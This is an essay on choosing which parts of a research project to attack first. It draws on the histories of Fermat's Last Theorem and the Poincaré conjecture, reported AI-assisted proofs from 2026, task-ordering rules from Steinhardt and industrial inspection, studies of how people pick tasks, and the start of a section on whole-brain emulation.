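A natural way to start on Fermat's claim about xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ is to rule out solutions for one exponent at a time. Fermat himself proved it for 4, Euler gave an argument for 3, and other mathematicians proved it for 5 and 7 in the nineteenth century. Only 4 and the odd primes need their own proofs, because a solution for exponent 15, for example, would also be a solution for exponent 3 made of fifth powers.

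Around 1850 Kummer proved Fermat's Last Theorem for a whole class of exponents at once. Ordinary whole numbers break into primes in only one way, but his proof used larger number systems, one for each prime exponent, in which this can fail. He called a prime "regular" if the failure was mild enough for his proof to work. The only irregular primes below 100 are 37, 59 and 67, but nobody could prove that there are infinitely many regular primes, let alone prove the theorem for all the irregular ones. By 1993 mathematicians had used computers and refinements of Kummer's method to check every exponent up to four million, which still left infinitely many unchecked.

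The proof came from another part of number theory. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − x, and a modular form is a highly symmetric function. Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura had conjectured that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is "modular", meaning that it corresponds to a modular form. In the 1980s Gerhard Frey supposed that Fermat's equation had a solution aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ and used it to define the curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ). He argued that this curve could not be modular. Jean-Pierre Serre made the argument precise except for one missing step, which Ken Ribet proved in 1986. After that, a proof that all curves of this type are modular would also prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

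Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993. The proof had a gap, which he and Richard Taylor repaired the following year. Wiles needed to prove Taniyama and Shimura's conjecture only for a large class of curves that included Frey's, and others proved the rest by 2001.

Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem covers every prime exponent from 5 upward, so it didn't need the separate proofs for 5 and 7, Kummer's theorem about regular primes, or the computer checks of exponents up to four million. It does need the two oldest cases, 3 and 4, because the argument from Frey's curve doesn't cover them. It also uses, throughout, the number theory that grew out of Kummer's ideal numbers.

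Someone planning in 1900 to prove Fermat's Last Theorem could hardly have listed modular forms as a prerequisite. Even after Ribet showed that a proof of the modularity conjecture would be enough, it was hard to judge how far off that proof was. John Coates, who had supervised Wiles's doctorate, later admitted that he hadn't expected to see the conjecture proved in his lifetime, but within eight years Wiles proved enough of it to establish Fermat's Last Theorem.

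### The Poincaré conjecture

In 1904 Henri Poincaré asked whether a finite three-dimensional space with no edge must be a three-dimensional sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. In two dimensions, a rubber band on the surface of a ball can always shrink to a point, but one around the ring of a doughnut gets stuck.

Mathematicians proved the higher-dimensional versions of the Poincaré conjecture before Poincaré's own three-dimensional case. Stephen Smale proved it for five dimensions and more around 1960, and Michael Freedman proved it for four in 1982. Extra dimensions help because they leave more room. Smale's method removes unwanted crossings by sliding one piece of the space past another, and three dimensions are too cramped for this. Freedman found an elaborate way to manage in four, but it didn't work in three either. Since one would expect lower dimensions to be easier,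 a planner who wanted to do the easy cases first would have had to discover which ones they were.

The successful proof of Poincaré's conjecture began with a broader conjecture by William Thurston, which includes Poincaré's as a special case. Thurston proposed that any finite three-dimensional space without an edge can be cut into pieces that each have one of eight standard geometries. In 1982 Richard Hamilton introduced Ricci flow, an equation that smooths out the curvature of a space roughly as heat spreads through a metal bar. He used it to prove Poincaré's conjecture for spaces whose curvature is positive in a suitable sense. In other spaces the flow could pinch off a thin neck where the curvature became infinite, and Hamilton couldn't control everything that could happen there.

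Grigori Perelman showed how to understand the pinches, cut them out and restart the flow. According to RTVI's *Осталось пять «задач тысячелетия»*, his first paper, from 2002, summed up years of work in 39 pages. His proof depends on Hamilton's equation and doesn't use the methods of Smale or Freedman. It also illustrates Polya's inventor's paradox, since its tools came from an attempt to prove Thurston's more general conjecture. Perelman later found a shortcut that proves Poincaré's conjecture without the last part of the argument for Thurston's, so even the more general conjecture wasn't a prerequisite.

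### What the researchers expected

Researchers came to agree on the answer to P versus NP, but not on when anyone would prove it. Gasarch polled them in 2002, 2012 and 2019, and received 100, 152 and 124 replies. The share who expected an answer before 2100 was roughly six in ten in the first poll, about half in the second and about two-thirds in the third. The samples were small and people chose whether to reply, so these changes may not mean much. Over the same years, the share who believed that P differs from NP rose from 61% to 83% and then to 88%. Forgacs (2026), in *AI, kvantové počítače a budúcnosť krypta*, puts the 2019 figure among experts at 99%.

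Gasarch has also published his past predictions about another problem, the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no practical algorithm can improve even slightly on the best known approximation. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011. In 2016 he expected one by 2026, which turned out to be right. But in January 2026 he thought it would take another ten to twenty years, and OpenAI released a claimed proof that October.

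### The AI proofs of 2026

That proof was one of many that AI companies released in the autumn of 2026. The most important came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. Someone still has to check that this statement matches the original problem.

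OpenAI's first major claim was about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. Mathematicians had spent decades on simpler fluid equations, especially the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the fluid's internal friction. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, OpenAI also started with an Euler problem, on which nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours before about 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes.

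This shows the order in which OpenAI did the work, but the public accounts don't show whether the Navier–Stokes proof uses the Euler result. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports OpenAI's description of a shrinking vortex in which the viscosity terms become very large and cancel against the others. That suggests the proof does more than add a little friction to an Euler solution, though it could still use ideas from one. OpenAI had heard a rumour that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. It learned only after finishing its own proof that their result was about the Euler equations with an outside force.

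OpenAI's proof also lets a smooth outside force act on the fluid. The company says this satisfies two statements in the Clay Institute's official problem description, but the proof doesn't show what a fluid does without such a force. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming a breakdown with no outside force. Five days later, Hindustan Times reported that a numerical certificate their proof depends on was still unreleased, and that nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the proof's Lean statement matched the actual problem.

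Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) wrote that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, but added "if the result holds up to further scrutiny". No full independent review seems to have appeared since, and reporters disagree about whether the problem has been solved. In late November, Hindustan Times still counted Poincaré's conjecture as the only solved Millennium problem, while Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* said OpenAI had solved Navier–Stokes in September.

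The October release is harder to assess because it is so large. The Next Web counted 722 papers, Understanding AI 706 significant results, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, 372. Aaronson wrote that only some had Lean certificates and that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) reported that several AI results without certificates had needed to be retracted by 20 November, but none with certificates had. The uncertified manuscripts are therefore best treated as claims that still need review.

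The certified results included the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had worked towards such a proof for many years. She noticed that the release also contained proofs of the conjecture's main applications that do not rely on it. If these proofs are correct, researchers could have reached those applications without first proving the conjecture, which had seemed necessary.

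### Assuming the answer and carrying on

Mathematicians also sometimes assume an answer to an open question and continue, an option that Aaronson's rule leaves out. Many papers do this with the Riemann hypothesis, which says in effect that the prime numbers stray as little as possible from the formula that predicts how many there are. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof, 17 million lines of Lean long, that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified the next day that both the statement and the proof were correct. Mathematicians who had assumed the hypothesis in their work now had a proof of it, and they had not had to wait for one before continuing.

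Relying on an unproved hypothesis can also go wrong. Hundreds of studies rely on the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that for some problems a computer can do little better than try nearly every possible answer. In October OpenAI and Anthropic each claimed to have disproved it. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that the two researchers who proposed the hypothesis are helping to organise an independent review. One of them, Ramamohan Paturi, said that the research built around it would not simply disappear. But if the disproofs hold, any result that assumes the hypothesis will need a new argument.

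The Riemann proof also made more use of an easier problem than Wiles's or Perelman's proofs did. Mathematicians long ago proved a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. In a letter that the blogger Zvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge called his argument a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's proof of that version. One ingredient of Stepanov's proof has no obvious counterpart among the whole numbers. Alpöge worked out two ideas in a toy setting and found the right place to apply them, and Claude then supplied key steps. The polynomial version served as what Polya called an auxiliary problem, since its method was useful even though its result could not be carried over.

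A weaker result from October was also useful on its own. AI had already proved that certain points, which the Riemann hypothesis places exactly on a line, lie within 3/8 of it. Aaronson thought this alone implied most of the hypothesis's consequences for number theory.

### How far off is P versus NP now?

On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that researchers had considered this result a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. On larger grids both are sums of enormous numbers of products. The determinant can still be calculated quickly, but the new papers prove that the permanent can't be if only addition and multiplication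 are used.

According to Anthropic documentation quoted in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, no human mathematician had checked the proof. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that the proof has passed three independently written checking programs.

Even the warm-up problem, separating the permanent from the determinant, had a supposed first stage that the proof skipped. Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni had designed a research programme, Geometric Complexity Theory, to solve this problem as a step towards P versus NP. Fortnow writes that Anthropic's proof uses essentially none of the programme's algebraic geometry. Part of the proof relies instead on diagonalization, an old technique that constructs something different from every item on a list. Aaronson thinks this is how the proofs avoid the natural-proofs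 barrier.

The two men drew very different conclusions about what comes next. Fortnow argued that the result gives no technique for handling the full power of ordinary computation. An arithmetic circuit, which can only add and multiply, may be much weaker than one built from logic gates. A computer can use random trials to check quickly whether an arithmetic circuit always gives zero, but the same question for logic circuits is as hard as anything in NP. On 3 December he still expected no proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime, "by man or machine", because too much had to be done first.

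OpenAI claimed to have proved that the work needed to multiply two *n* × *n* grids of numbers grows as *n* to the power 9/4, and that no method can do better. Aaronson had never expected proving that the power must be greater than 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. The day after OpenAI's claim, he wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far".

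Fortnow had stressed that a proof must rule out every efficient algorithm. A commenter named Patrick replied that people could once have said the same of Kepler's conjecture about packing spheres, which requires ruling out every possible arrangement, and mathematicians eventually proved it. Recent forecasts also give some reason to doubt a confident "not in my lifetime". Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, had put only a 10% chance on another Millennium problem being solved by the end of 2026. It also reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

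But those mistakes don't show that P versus NP will be solved soon. Alpöge could adapt a proof from a version of his problem that others had already solved. P versus NP may now have a solved version too, VP ≠ VNP, but Fortnow and Aaronson disagree about how much its methods will help. Even a helpful version may not lead to the main result quickly. André Weil proved the polynomial version of the Riemann hypothesis in the 1940s, and the original took about eighty more years.

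## The riskiest part or the easiest part first

Someone with a plan for reaching a goal still has to decide which part to attempt first. Aaronson advised starting with the easier questions. Astro Teller (2016), in *Tackle the Monkey First*, gave advice that sounds like the opposite. Teller runs X, a laboratory that Google founded to work on long-shot technology, and his example is a project to teach a monkey to recite Shakespeare while standing on a pedestal.

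Teller thinks the team should spend no time on the pedestal. If the monkey never learns to talk, nobody will need one. He expects a few people to build it anyway, because the boss will eventually ask about progress, and a good pedestal makes a better impression than a list of reasons why monkeys don't talk.

He also gives the real case of Foghorn, a team at X that developed a way to turn seawater into carbon-neutral fuel. Building the core technology was relatively straightforward, and the hard question was whether the fuel could compete on price. X would stop investing unless the team could show that this was possible within five years, and the team eventually closed the project itself. This is a single case, picked by the head of the laboratory, and we don't know how a team that worked in another order would have done. Still, it is a useful reminder that a project's monkey may be a dull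 question about costs, even if visitors want to see the machine, which is the pedestal.

### Failure chance per unit cost

Suppose a project has two parts, A and B, and both must succeed. Attempting A costs c_A and succeeds with probability p_A, and attempting B costs c_B and succeeds with probability p_B. Someone who starts with A always pays for A, but pays for B only if A succeeds. On average, that comes to

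c_A + p_A·c_B.

Starting with B costs c_B + p_B·c_A on average. A should therefore go first when

c_A + p_A·c_B < c_B + p_B·c_A.

Collecting the terms in c_A on one side and those in c_B on the other gives c_A(1 − p_B) < c_B(1 − p_A). Dividing both sides by c_A·c_B then gives

(1 − p_A)/c_A > (1 − p_B)/c_B.

A task's *failure chance per unit cost* is the probability that it fails divided by the cost of attempting it. The task with the higher figure goes first. The order doesn't change the project's chance of success, which is p_A·p_B either way. It only affects how much people spend before they find out that the project has failed.

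A pedestal has almost no chance of failing, so it goes last however long it takes to build. But the riskiest task doesn't always go first. Suppose training the monkey would take 2,000 days and has a 99% chance of failing, while getting a permit to keep the monkey takes five days and has a 20% chance of refusal. The chance of failure per day is about 0.04 for the permit, 80 times the 0.0005 for the training. A team that applies for the permit first will spend 1,605 days on average, compared with 2,000 for a team that starts with the training. On its website, X recommends tackling the monkey first as "almost always best", but cases like this one are exceptions.

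The same comparison works for longer lists. Swapping two neighbouring tasks that are in the wrong order lowers the average cost without affecting any other task, because people reach the later tasks only if both of these succeed. Repeating these swaps sorts the whole list by chance of failure per unit cost, from highest to lowest. Finding the best of the 3,628,800 possible orders for ten tasks therefore takes only ten divisions and a sort.

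Industrial engineers worked out this rule for factory inspection long before anyone applied it to the monkey example. An inspector gives an item a series of tests and rejects it as soon as it fails one, so she wants the order that costs least on average. In 1959 a researcher named Price described the problem and proposed comparing every possible order. L. G. Mitten published a shorter solution in 1960, which is to divide the cost of each test by its chance of rejecting the item and run the test with the smallest result first. This is the same rule with the ratio inverted. Grieshop's *An Analysis of the System Effectiveness of a Sequential Manpower Training Model* (1972), a master's thesis about army training, covers this history. In *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem*, Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar describe the inspection problem as a special case of a standard scheduling problem, in which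 the best order depends on how long each job takes and how much it matters.

A researcher usually attempts a project once, so she has to guess how likely each part is to fail, unlike an inspector, who can count how many of the last thousand items failed each test.

### An easy task and a hard one

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt applied this kind of reasoning to his own work in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*. He used to warm up with the easy parts of a project. Often an obstacle in the hard part then forced him to scrap the whole plan, which wasted most of his work on the easy parts. But he doesn't recommend simply reversing the order. A task may feel hard because it is likely to fail, which is a reason to do it early, or because it takes a long time, which is a reason to do it later.

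In one of his examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, while a hard one takes four hours and has a 40% chance. Starting with the easy task takes 30 + 0.9 × 240 = 246 minutes on average. Starting with the hard one takes 240 + 0.4 × 30 = 252. The easy task should go first even though the hard one is six times as likely to fail, because the easy one takes an eighth as long.

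This result is sensitive to the estimates. The hard task should go first if it takes two hours, or if the easy one has a 95% chance of success. Steinhardt says the probabilities in his examples are made up and that nobody can estimate real ones so well. But when the choice is close, picking the wrong order wastes little time, in this case six minutes out of about four hours. The expected time lost is the product of the two tasks' durations and the difference between their failure chances per unit of time, so it approaches zero as those two rates get closer.

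So far the calculation has assumed that people find out whether a task has failed only when they reach the end of it. Steinhardt also considers tasks that can fail at any moment, with the same chance of failure in each minute that the work continues. If that rate is λ, the probability of getting through *t* minutes without failing is e^(−λt). Setting this equal to the task's success probability *p* gives

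λ = −ln(p)/t.

The rate is 0.0035 a minute for the easy task and 0.0038 for the hard task, so the hard task should now go first.

The rule hasn't changed, but the hard task now takes less time to try. Completing it still takes 240 minutes, but most attempts end early, so the average attempt takes about 157. Dividing the 60% chance of failure by 157 gives 0.0038. The easy task nearly always runs to the end, so its average barely falls, from 30 minutes to 28. The two orders then take about 169 and 170 minutes, which makes the choice even closer than before. Steinhardt thinks both assumptions are probably somewhat wrong in practice.

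The order matters more in another of his examples. A tricky calculation of a familiar kind takes 12 hours and has a 90% chance of success, while an unfamiliar task takes two hours and has a 65% chance. Starting with the calculation takes 13.8 hours on average, and starting with the unfamiliar task takes 9.8. The unfamiliar task is both shorter and riskier, so doing it first saves time on either assumption about when failures appear.

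Steinhardt expects sorting tasks this way to improve efficiency by a factor of two or three, but the better order saves only about 2% in one example and 29% in the other. He reports that he made little progress for over a year before adopting his approach, and afterwards finished a project every four months on average. However, he made other changes too, and he is only one researcher.

### De-risking

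He thinks researchers can gain much more by looking for low-effort ways to find out whether a task is feasible, rather than only choosing between completing it and leaving it alone. He calls this de-risking the task. His basic pattern is to de-risk every part of the project as far as possible before carrying out any part in full.

Suppose a researcher wants to prepare a large dataset and train a model on it. Before training, she has to find enough disk space, convert the files and add information from other sources. The rule for ordering tasks doesn't help, because only one order is possible. But she can download a few thousand examples, read some of them and compute simple statistics, which will show her within the day if the data are unsuitable.

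The easy and hard tasks show how much such a test can be worth. Suppose a 20-minute test would expose two-thirds of the cases in which the hard task is going to fail, and would never reject it wrongly. The test then ends the project 40% of the time. If the hard task passes, its chance of success rises from 40% to 67%, and the researcher should do the easy task next and the hard task last. On average this takes

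20 + 0.6 × (30 + 0.9 × 240) ≈ 168 minutes,

compared with 246 without the test. The saving is 13 times as large as the six minutes at stake in choosing the order. The test would be worth running even if it took an hour and a half.

This also changes what "the hard part first" means, because the quickest plan in the example is to test the hard part, do the easy part, and then do the hard part. Foghorn's question about price was similar, since a team can estimate what fuel will cost without building a plant to make it.

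Steinhardt describes several tests of this kind. In one, a system needs three components and one is hard to build, so the researcher can substitute a fake version that cheats, for example by looking up the right answers, and see how well the whole system works. If the system still performs badly, she needn't build the real component. He warns that this test is a poor choice when the main doubt is whether anyone can build that component, because the fake version doesn't test that.

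In mathematics, a quick test of an approach is often to search for a counterexample. One counterexample to an intermediate claim rules out any proof that depends on it. A researcher can also check whether her argument would work equally well for a statement she knows is false. Complexity theorists can use the oracles of Baker, Gill and Solovay to test arguments about P versus NP in this way.

Unlike the test in the 20-minute example, real tests sometimes reject a task that would have worked. Steinhardt points out that someone who says "I tried X and it didn't work" may have tried one version out of a thousand. He therefore asks why something failed, and doesn't rule out an idea merely because he feels discouraged. When he feels pessimistic, he tries to show that the idea can't work, and if he fails, he often becomes more optimistic.

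### When the rule gives the wrong order

The rule assumes that the project needs every part, that the parts succeed or fail independently, that one failure ends the project, and that a finished part is worth nothing without the others. In research, all of these assumptions are often false.

Suppose Steinhardt's easy and hard tasks were two routes to the same result, so that one success would be enough. Starting with the easy task would take 30 + 0.1 × 240 = 54 minutes on average, and starting with the hard one would take 258. When tasks are alternatives, it is best to try them in order of their chance of *success* per unit of time, highest first. A planner who mistakes a stepping stone for a prerequisite question may therefore try an unpromising route first because she thinks it has to be settled before anything else.

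The chances aren't independent if work on one part teaches people something about another. Polya's advice to begin with an easier problem depends on this kind of learning. If doing the easy task first taught the researcher enough to finish the hard one in 200 minutes instead of 240, the average time for that order would fall from 246 minutes to 210. That reduction is far larger than any effect the rule accounts for in this example.

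Parts can also depend on each other. Steinhardt imagines a plan with three steps and ten ways of attempting each. If people can test each step separately, they need at most 30 attempts. If a step works only when the others are also done the right way, they may have to try 1,000 combinations. He then prefers to look for a reason why a whole family of attempts must fail. He once spent months trying different approaches to a problem before he realised that they were all failing for the same reason, although he'd had the evidence for this since the first couple of weeks.

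A failed attempt doesn't end a project if people can try again, for example by looking for other data when the first set is unsuitable. Grieshop analysed a scheme for army training, proposed by Miller, in which recruits could retake a subject several times before the army dropped them. Miller had extended Mitten's rule to cover retakes by dividing the chance of failing *every* permitted attempt by the average cost of all the attempts a recruit would make.

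For example, if an attempt takes ten days and has a 50% chance of success, the failure chance per day is 0.05 when only one attempt is possible. With two attempts, the chance of failing both is 25% and the average time is 15 days, so the failure chance per day falls to about 0.017. A task that people can retry should therefore come later in the plan than its first attempt alone would suggest. This assumes that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which wasn't true when Steinhardt spent months on approaches that shared a flaw.

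### Pedestals and theorems

The remaining assumption is that finished parts have no value on their own, and it explains much of the conflict between Teller's advice and Aaronson's. Even a well-carved pedestal is useless if it stays empty, but a theorem remains true, and other people can use it even if nobody reaches the main goal.

In the earlier example of the 12-hour calculation and the unfamiliar two-hour task, the rule is to start with the unfamiliar task, which saves four hours on average. But the calculation should go first if other researchers want its result for its own sake. The researcher will then do the calculation even if the unfamiliar task fails, so starting with the unfamiliar task always takes 2 + 12 = 14 hours. Starting with the calculation still takes 13.8 hours on average, because she can skip the unfamiliar task if the calculation fails.

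The advantage is only 12 minutes, but starting with the safe task no longer adds four hours. The same argument applies to any task worth doing even without the rest of the project. People will do it eventually, so putting it off saves them nothing, while doing it early might reveal that the project won't work.

Many tasks have some standalone value but not enough to justify them. If success at A is worth v_A by itself, and the project still ends at the first failure, comparing the two orders gives a slightly longer rule: A goes first when

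(p_A·v_A − c_A)/(1 − p_A) > (p_B·v_B − c_B)/(1 − p_B).

When v_A and v_B are zero, this reduces to the original rule. In *Optimal Scheduling under Adverse Selection & Hidden Actions*, Agastya and Birulin (2021) study projects of this kind, such as drug development, where a company stops work on a drug as soon as a trial shows that it is harmful or doesn't work. They define a task's expected benefit as its chance of success times what success adds by itself. They find that if two tasks have the same cost and expected benefit, the riskier one should go first, and if they have the same cost and risk, the one with the greater benefit should go first.

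Commercial projects may be less all-or-nothing than Teller's monkey example. Adner and Feiler, who study ventures that depend on several partners, note that an innovator can often keep some of the value when one partner fails to deliver. For example, if X had found a cheaper way to extract carbon from seawater while working on its fuel, somebody else might have bought the method.

Aaronson's case is near the other extreme. A proof that P differs from PSPACE would be a major theorem even if P versus NP stayed open for another century, so someone who found one would have no reason to regret working on that problem first.

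Standalone value explains only part of the disagreement. Teller assumes that someone can start training the monkey tomorrow. Aaronson thought that nobody could make a serious start on P versus NP or human-level AI until researchers had answered some easier questions. If he was right, only one order is possible. His easier questions were also much more like the monkey than the pedestal. They were famous open problems on which most attempts fail, so they could have a high failure chance per unit cost themselves.

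Standalone value can become an excuse for doing the easy part first, because almost any work might prove useful one day. A fair test is whether anyone would pay for the easy part if they knew for certain that the hard part would fail. In pure research, the answer will sometimes be unknown.

### A distant answer as a guide

An answer can also be valuable because it makes other questions easier, which is sometimes a reason to work far beyond what people know. In *A Quest for Knowledge*, Carnehl and Schneider (2021) start from Medawar's remark about the most important problems that scientists think they can solve, and build a mathematical model of how far from existing knowledge such a problem should be.

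In their model, every question is a point on a line and the answers follow a random path. Neighbouring questions therefore tend to have similar answers, so knowing one answer helps in guessing those nearby. If all the known answers lie on one side of a question, the uncertainty of the guess, measured by its variance, equals the distance to the nearest known answer. If the question lies between two known answers, at distance *a* from one and *b* from the other, the uncertainty is ab/(a + b), which is less than either distance.

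People act on a guess only if its uncertainty is below some limit. If we take that limit as one unit of distance, a discovery *d* units beyond the last known answer adds a value of d − d²/6, for *d* up to four. A discovery one unit away adds 0.83, and one three units away adds the most, 1.5. Beyond three units the benefit falls, because people can't make useful guesses about many of the questions in between. A discovery six units away adds about 1.15.

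But the distant discovery also helps the next researcher. The question three units out had an uncertainty of 3 before the discovery. It now lies halfway between two known answers, so its uncertainty is 3 × 3/6 = 1.5. The next researcher has a narrower range of answers to search, so she is more likely to succeed with the same effort. Carnehl and Schneider call such a discovery a moonshot, and find that it is worth paying for if society is patient and the cost of research is neither very low nor very high. Patience matters because most of the benefit comes later, when other people fill the gap.

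Left to themselves, the researchers in the model choose questions too close to what is already known, because they don't consider how their work would help later researchers. This is a good argument against always taking the next easy question, but a weaker one for going straight to the main goal, because the model has no main goal, only the general aim of knowing more. Its researchers can also attempt a question at any distance if they put in the effort, whereas Aaronson's complaint about P versus NP was that nobody knew what to put the effort into.

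The model also leaves out what can be learned from failed attempts at distant questions. Kummer's unsuccessful work on Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, produced his ideal numbers.

### What people actually choose

Teller claims that people build the pedestal first, but some of the experiments that come closest to testing this found nearly the opposite bias. *The Worst-First Heuristic* (Lewis, Feiler and Adner, 2022) reports nine online experiments, with 3,653 participants in all, on how people try to improve their chances when two things must both go right.

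Suppose someone wins a prize only if two independent events both happen, one with a 20% chance and the other with a 40% chance. The overall chance is 8%. Raising either the 20% to 35% or the 40% to 70% would bring it to 14%, so the two improvements are worth the same. People tended to prefer improving the less likely event, although the researchers had expected them to prefer the 30-point rise because it looks bigger.

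In one experiment, 252 participants each considered eight lotteries of this kind with small cash prizes. They could improve one of the chances by repeatedly typing the letters "ab". For example, typing them 45 times might raise a 40% chance to 50% in one lottery, or a 20% chance to 25% in another. Either change raised the overall chance of winning from 8% to 10%. Participants agreed to do the typing 59% of the time when it raised the chance of the less likely event, and 49% of the time when it raised the chance of the more likely one.

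Another experiment, with 248 participants, made the improvement to the more likely event one to four percentage points larger, so that it was the slightly better option. People were still five to nine percentage points less likely to work for it. The bias remained in a third experiment that displayed the overall chances, and it appeared again when managers read about a business project described without numbers. It didn't appear when the researchers presented the same options as a choice between two separate lotteries.

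In Tuck School of Business' *Why Managers May Forgo Small Wins*, Daniel Feiler explained the mistake. He said people are right that one extra percentage point helps more when added to the less likely event, but "they use that logic like a sledgehammer". The effect is modest and applies to people who were paying attention. Lewis and colleagues excluded many participants, often for misunderstanding the instructions, and the less attentive ones showed signs of the opposite bias.

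Participants in these experiments chose what to *improve*, and they couldn't save effort by discovering a failure early. The results don't contradict Teller, since a manager might spend most of the budget on training the monkey and still have the pedestal built first. But they suggest that people who are shown the chances of success easily notice the riskiest part, and may even put too much into it.

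*Task Selection and Workload*, a 2017 working paper by KC, Staats and colleagues, provides evidence about task order from real work. It covers more than 90,000 visits over two years to the emergency department of a hospital on the US East Coast. Doctors chose their next patient from a shared electronic queue, and the researchers could reconstruct who was waiting at each moment. They counted a patient as easy if the triage nurse had judged the case less urgent, which was true of 18% of patients.

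With each additional patient already in a doctor's care, the odds that she would pick an easy patient next rose by 18%. A doctor who would otherwise pick an easy patient 18% of the time would do so about 21% of the time with one more patient in her care. At an average workload, easy patients took a little over half as long as the others, so choosing them made the doctor faster in the short run. But the doctors who favoured easy patients most when busy were slower in the long run and brought in less revenue. The researchers thought these doctors might be missing the chance to learn from difficult cases, although doctors who were slower to begin with may also have had more reason to pick easy ones.

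KC, Staats and colleagues (2020) used six years of data in the version published in Management Science, and described the habit as a preference rather than a bias. Both versions also include a laboratory study of why people do it, but that study deserves less weight. Francesca Gino, one of the four researchers, ran it, and other researchers have since accused her of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators report who handled the data in their joint work, the other three say they never had the raw data from the laboratory study. They also say she did not help collect the hospital data.

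A separate study, reported by NEJM Journal Watch, found a similar habit among 62 emergency doctors at one teaching hospital. Towards the end of their shifts, the doctors tended to choose younger and healthier patients with simpler complaints, such as a cough or a wound. The study covered nearly 300,000 patients seen between 2010 and 2015.

Unlike building a pedestal, treating each patient is worthwhile whatever happens to the next one. Taking the quickest cases first can be sensible, because it shortens the average time until a patient's treatment is finished. If one patient needs an hour and another needs three, seeing the quick one first means they are finished after one hour and four, an average of 2.5. The other order gives three hours and four, an average of 3.5. The hospital studies are good evidence that busy and tired people are drawn to tasks they can finish. Whether this harms a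 research project depends on what the finished tasks are worth if the project fails.

Researchers seem to feel the same attraction. Carnehl and Schneider cite a study by Foster and colleagues, which found that biomedical chemists chose cautious questions, close to what was already known, much more often than risky ones. Some of the answers will be useful to other chemists for decades, but others may be steps in a plan that chemists abandoned when they finally tried the difficult reaction.

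## Whole-brain emulation: from the worm to the human brain

Nobody has yet built a faithful emulation of the roundworm *C. elegans*, though biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. The diagram maps the worm's neurons, the cells that process signals, and its synapses, the small junctions where neurons pass most of their signals to each other. The worm has 302 neurons by the usual count, an adult fruit fly about 140,000, a mouse about 70 million and a person about 86 billion. Brain emulation seems to suit the advice to start small, since a researcher could emulate the worm, apply what she learned to the fly, and work her way up to the human brain.

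### The same behaviour for the same reasons

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the field's first roadmap, distinguished emulation from simulation. An emulation reproduces a brain's internal causes at a chosen level of detail, whereas a simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, by any means, given the same starting conditions and inputs.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between imitating a person and emulating one with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make something up. A true emulation of the writer would either remember the event or report having no memory of it.

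The hardest question in the field is how much detail an emulation needs. A programmer can represent a neuron as a single point with a voltage, as a tree of connected compartments, or as interacting molecules. Nobody knows which of these is enough. In the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons argues that any viable emulation needs at least a wiring diagram, some cells other than neurons, chemical systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with experience. No existing model has all of these.

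Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the animal's neurons, and they assess its accuracy separately. A model can therefore contain every neuron in a brain and still fall well short of emulating it. Some careful models cover only a small circuit.

### Recording, mapping and modelling

To emulate a brain, researchers have to record its activity, map its structure and build a working model from the results. Each task limits the other two.

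Researchers can record activity only while the animal is alive. They can push electrodes into the brain to detect the brief electrical pulses, or spikes, of a few hundred to a few thousand neurons. They can also use calcium imaging, which involves altering an animal's genes so that its neurons glow when active, then filming them through a microscope. This captures many more neurons, but usually too slowly to pick out single spikes.

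Mapping the structure destroys the brain. Technicians preserve it with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. The result is a connectome. Researchers therefore have to record an animal's neural activity before they map its brain, and any later recording requires another animal.

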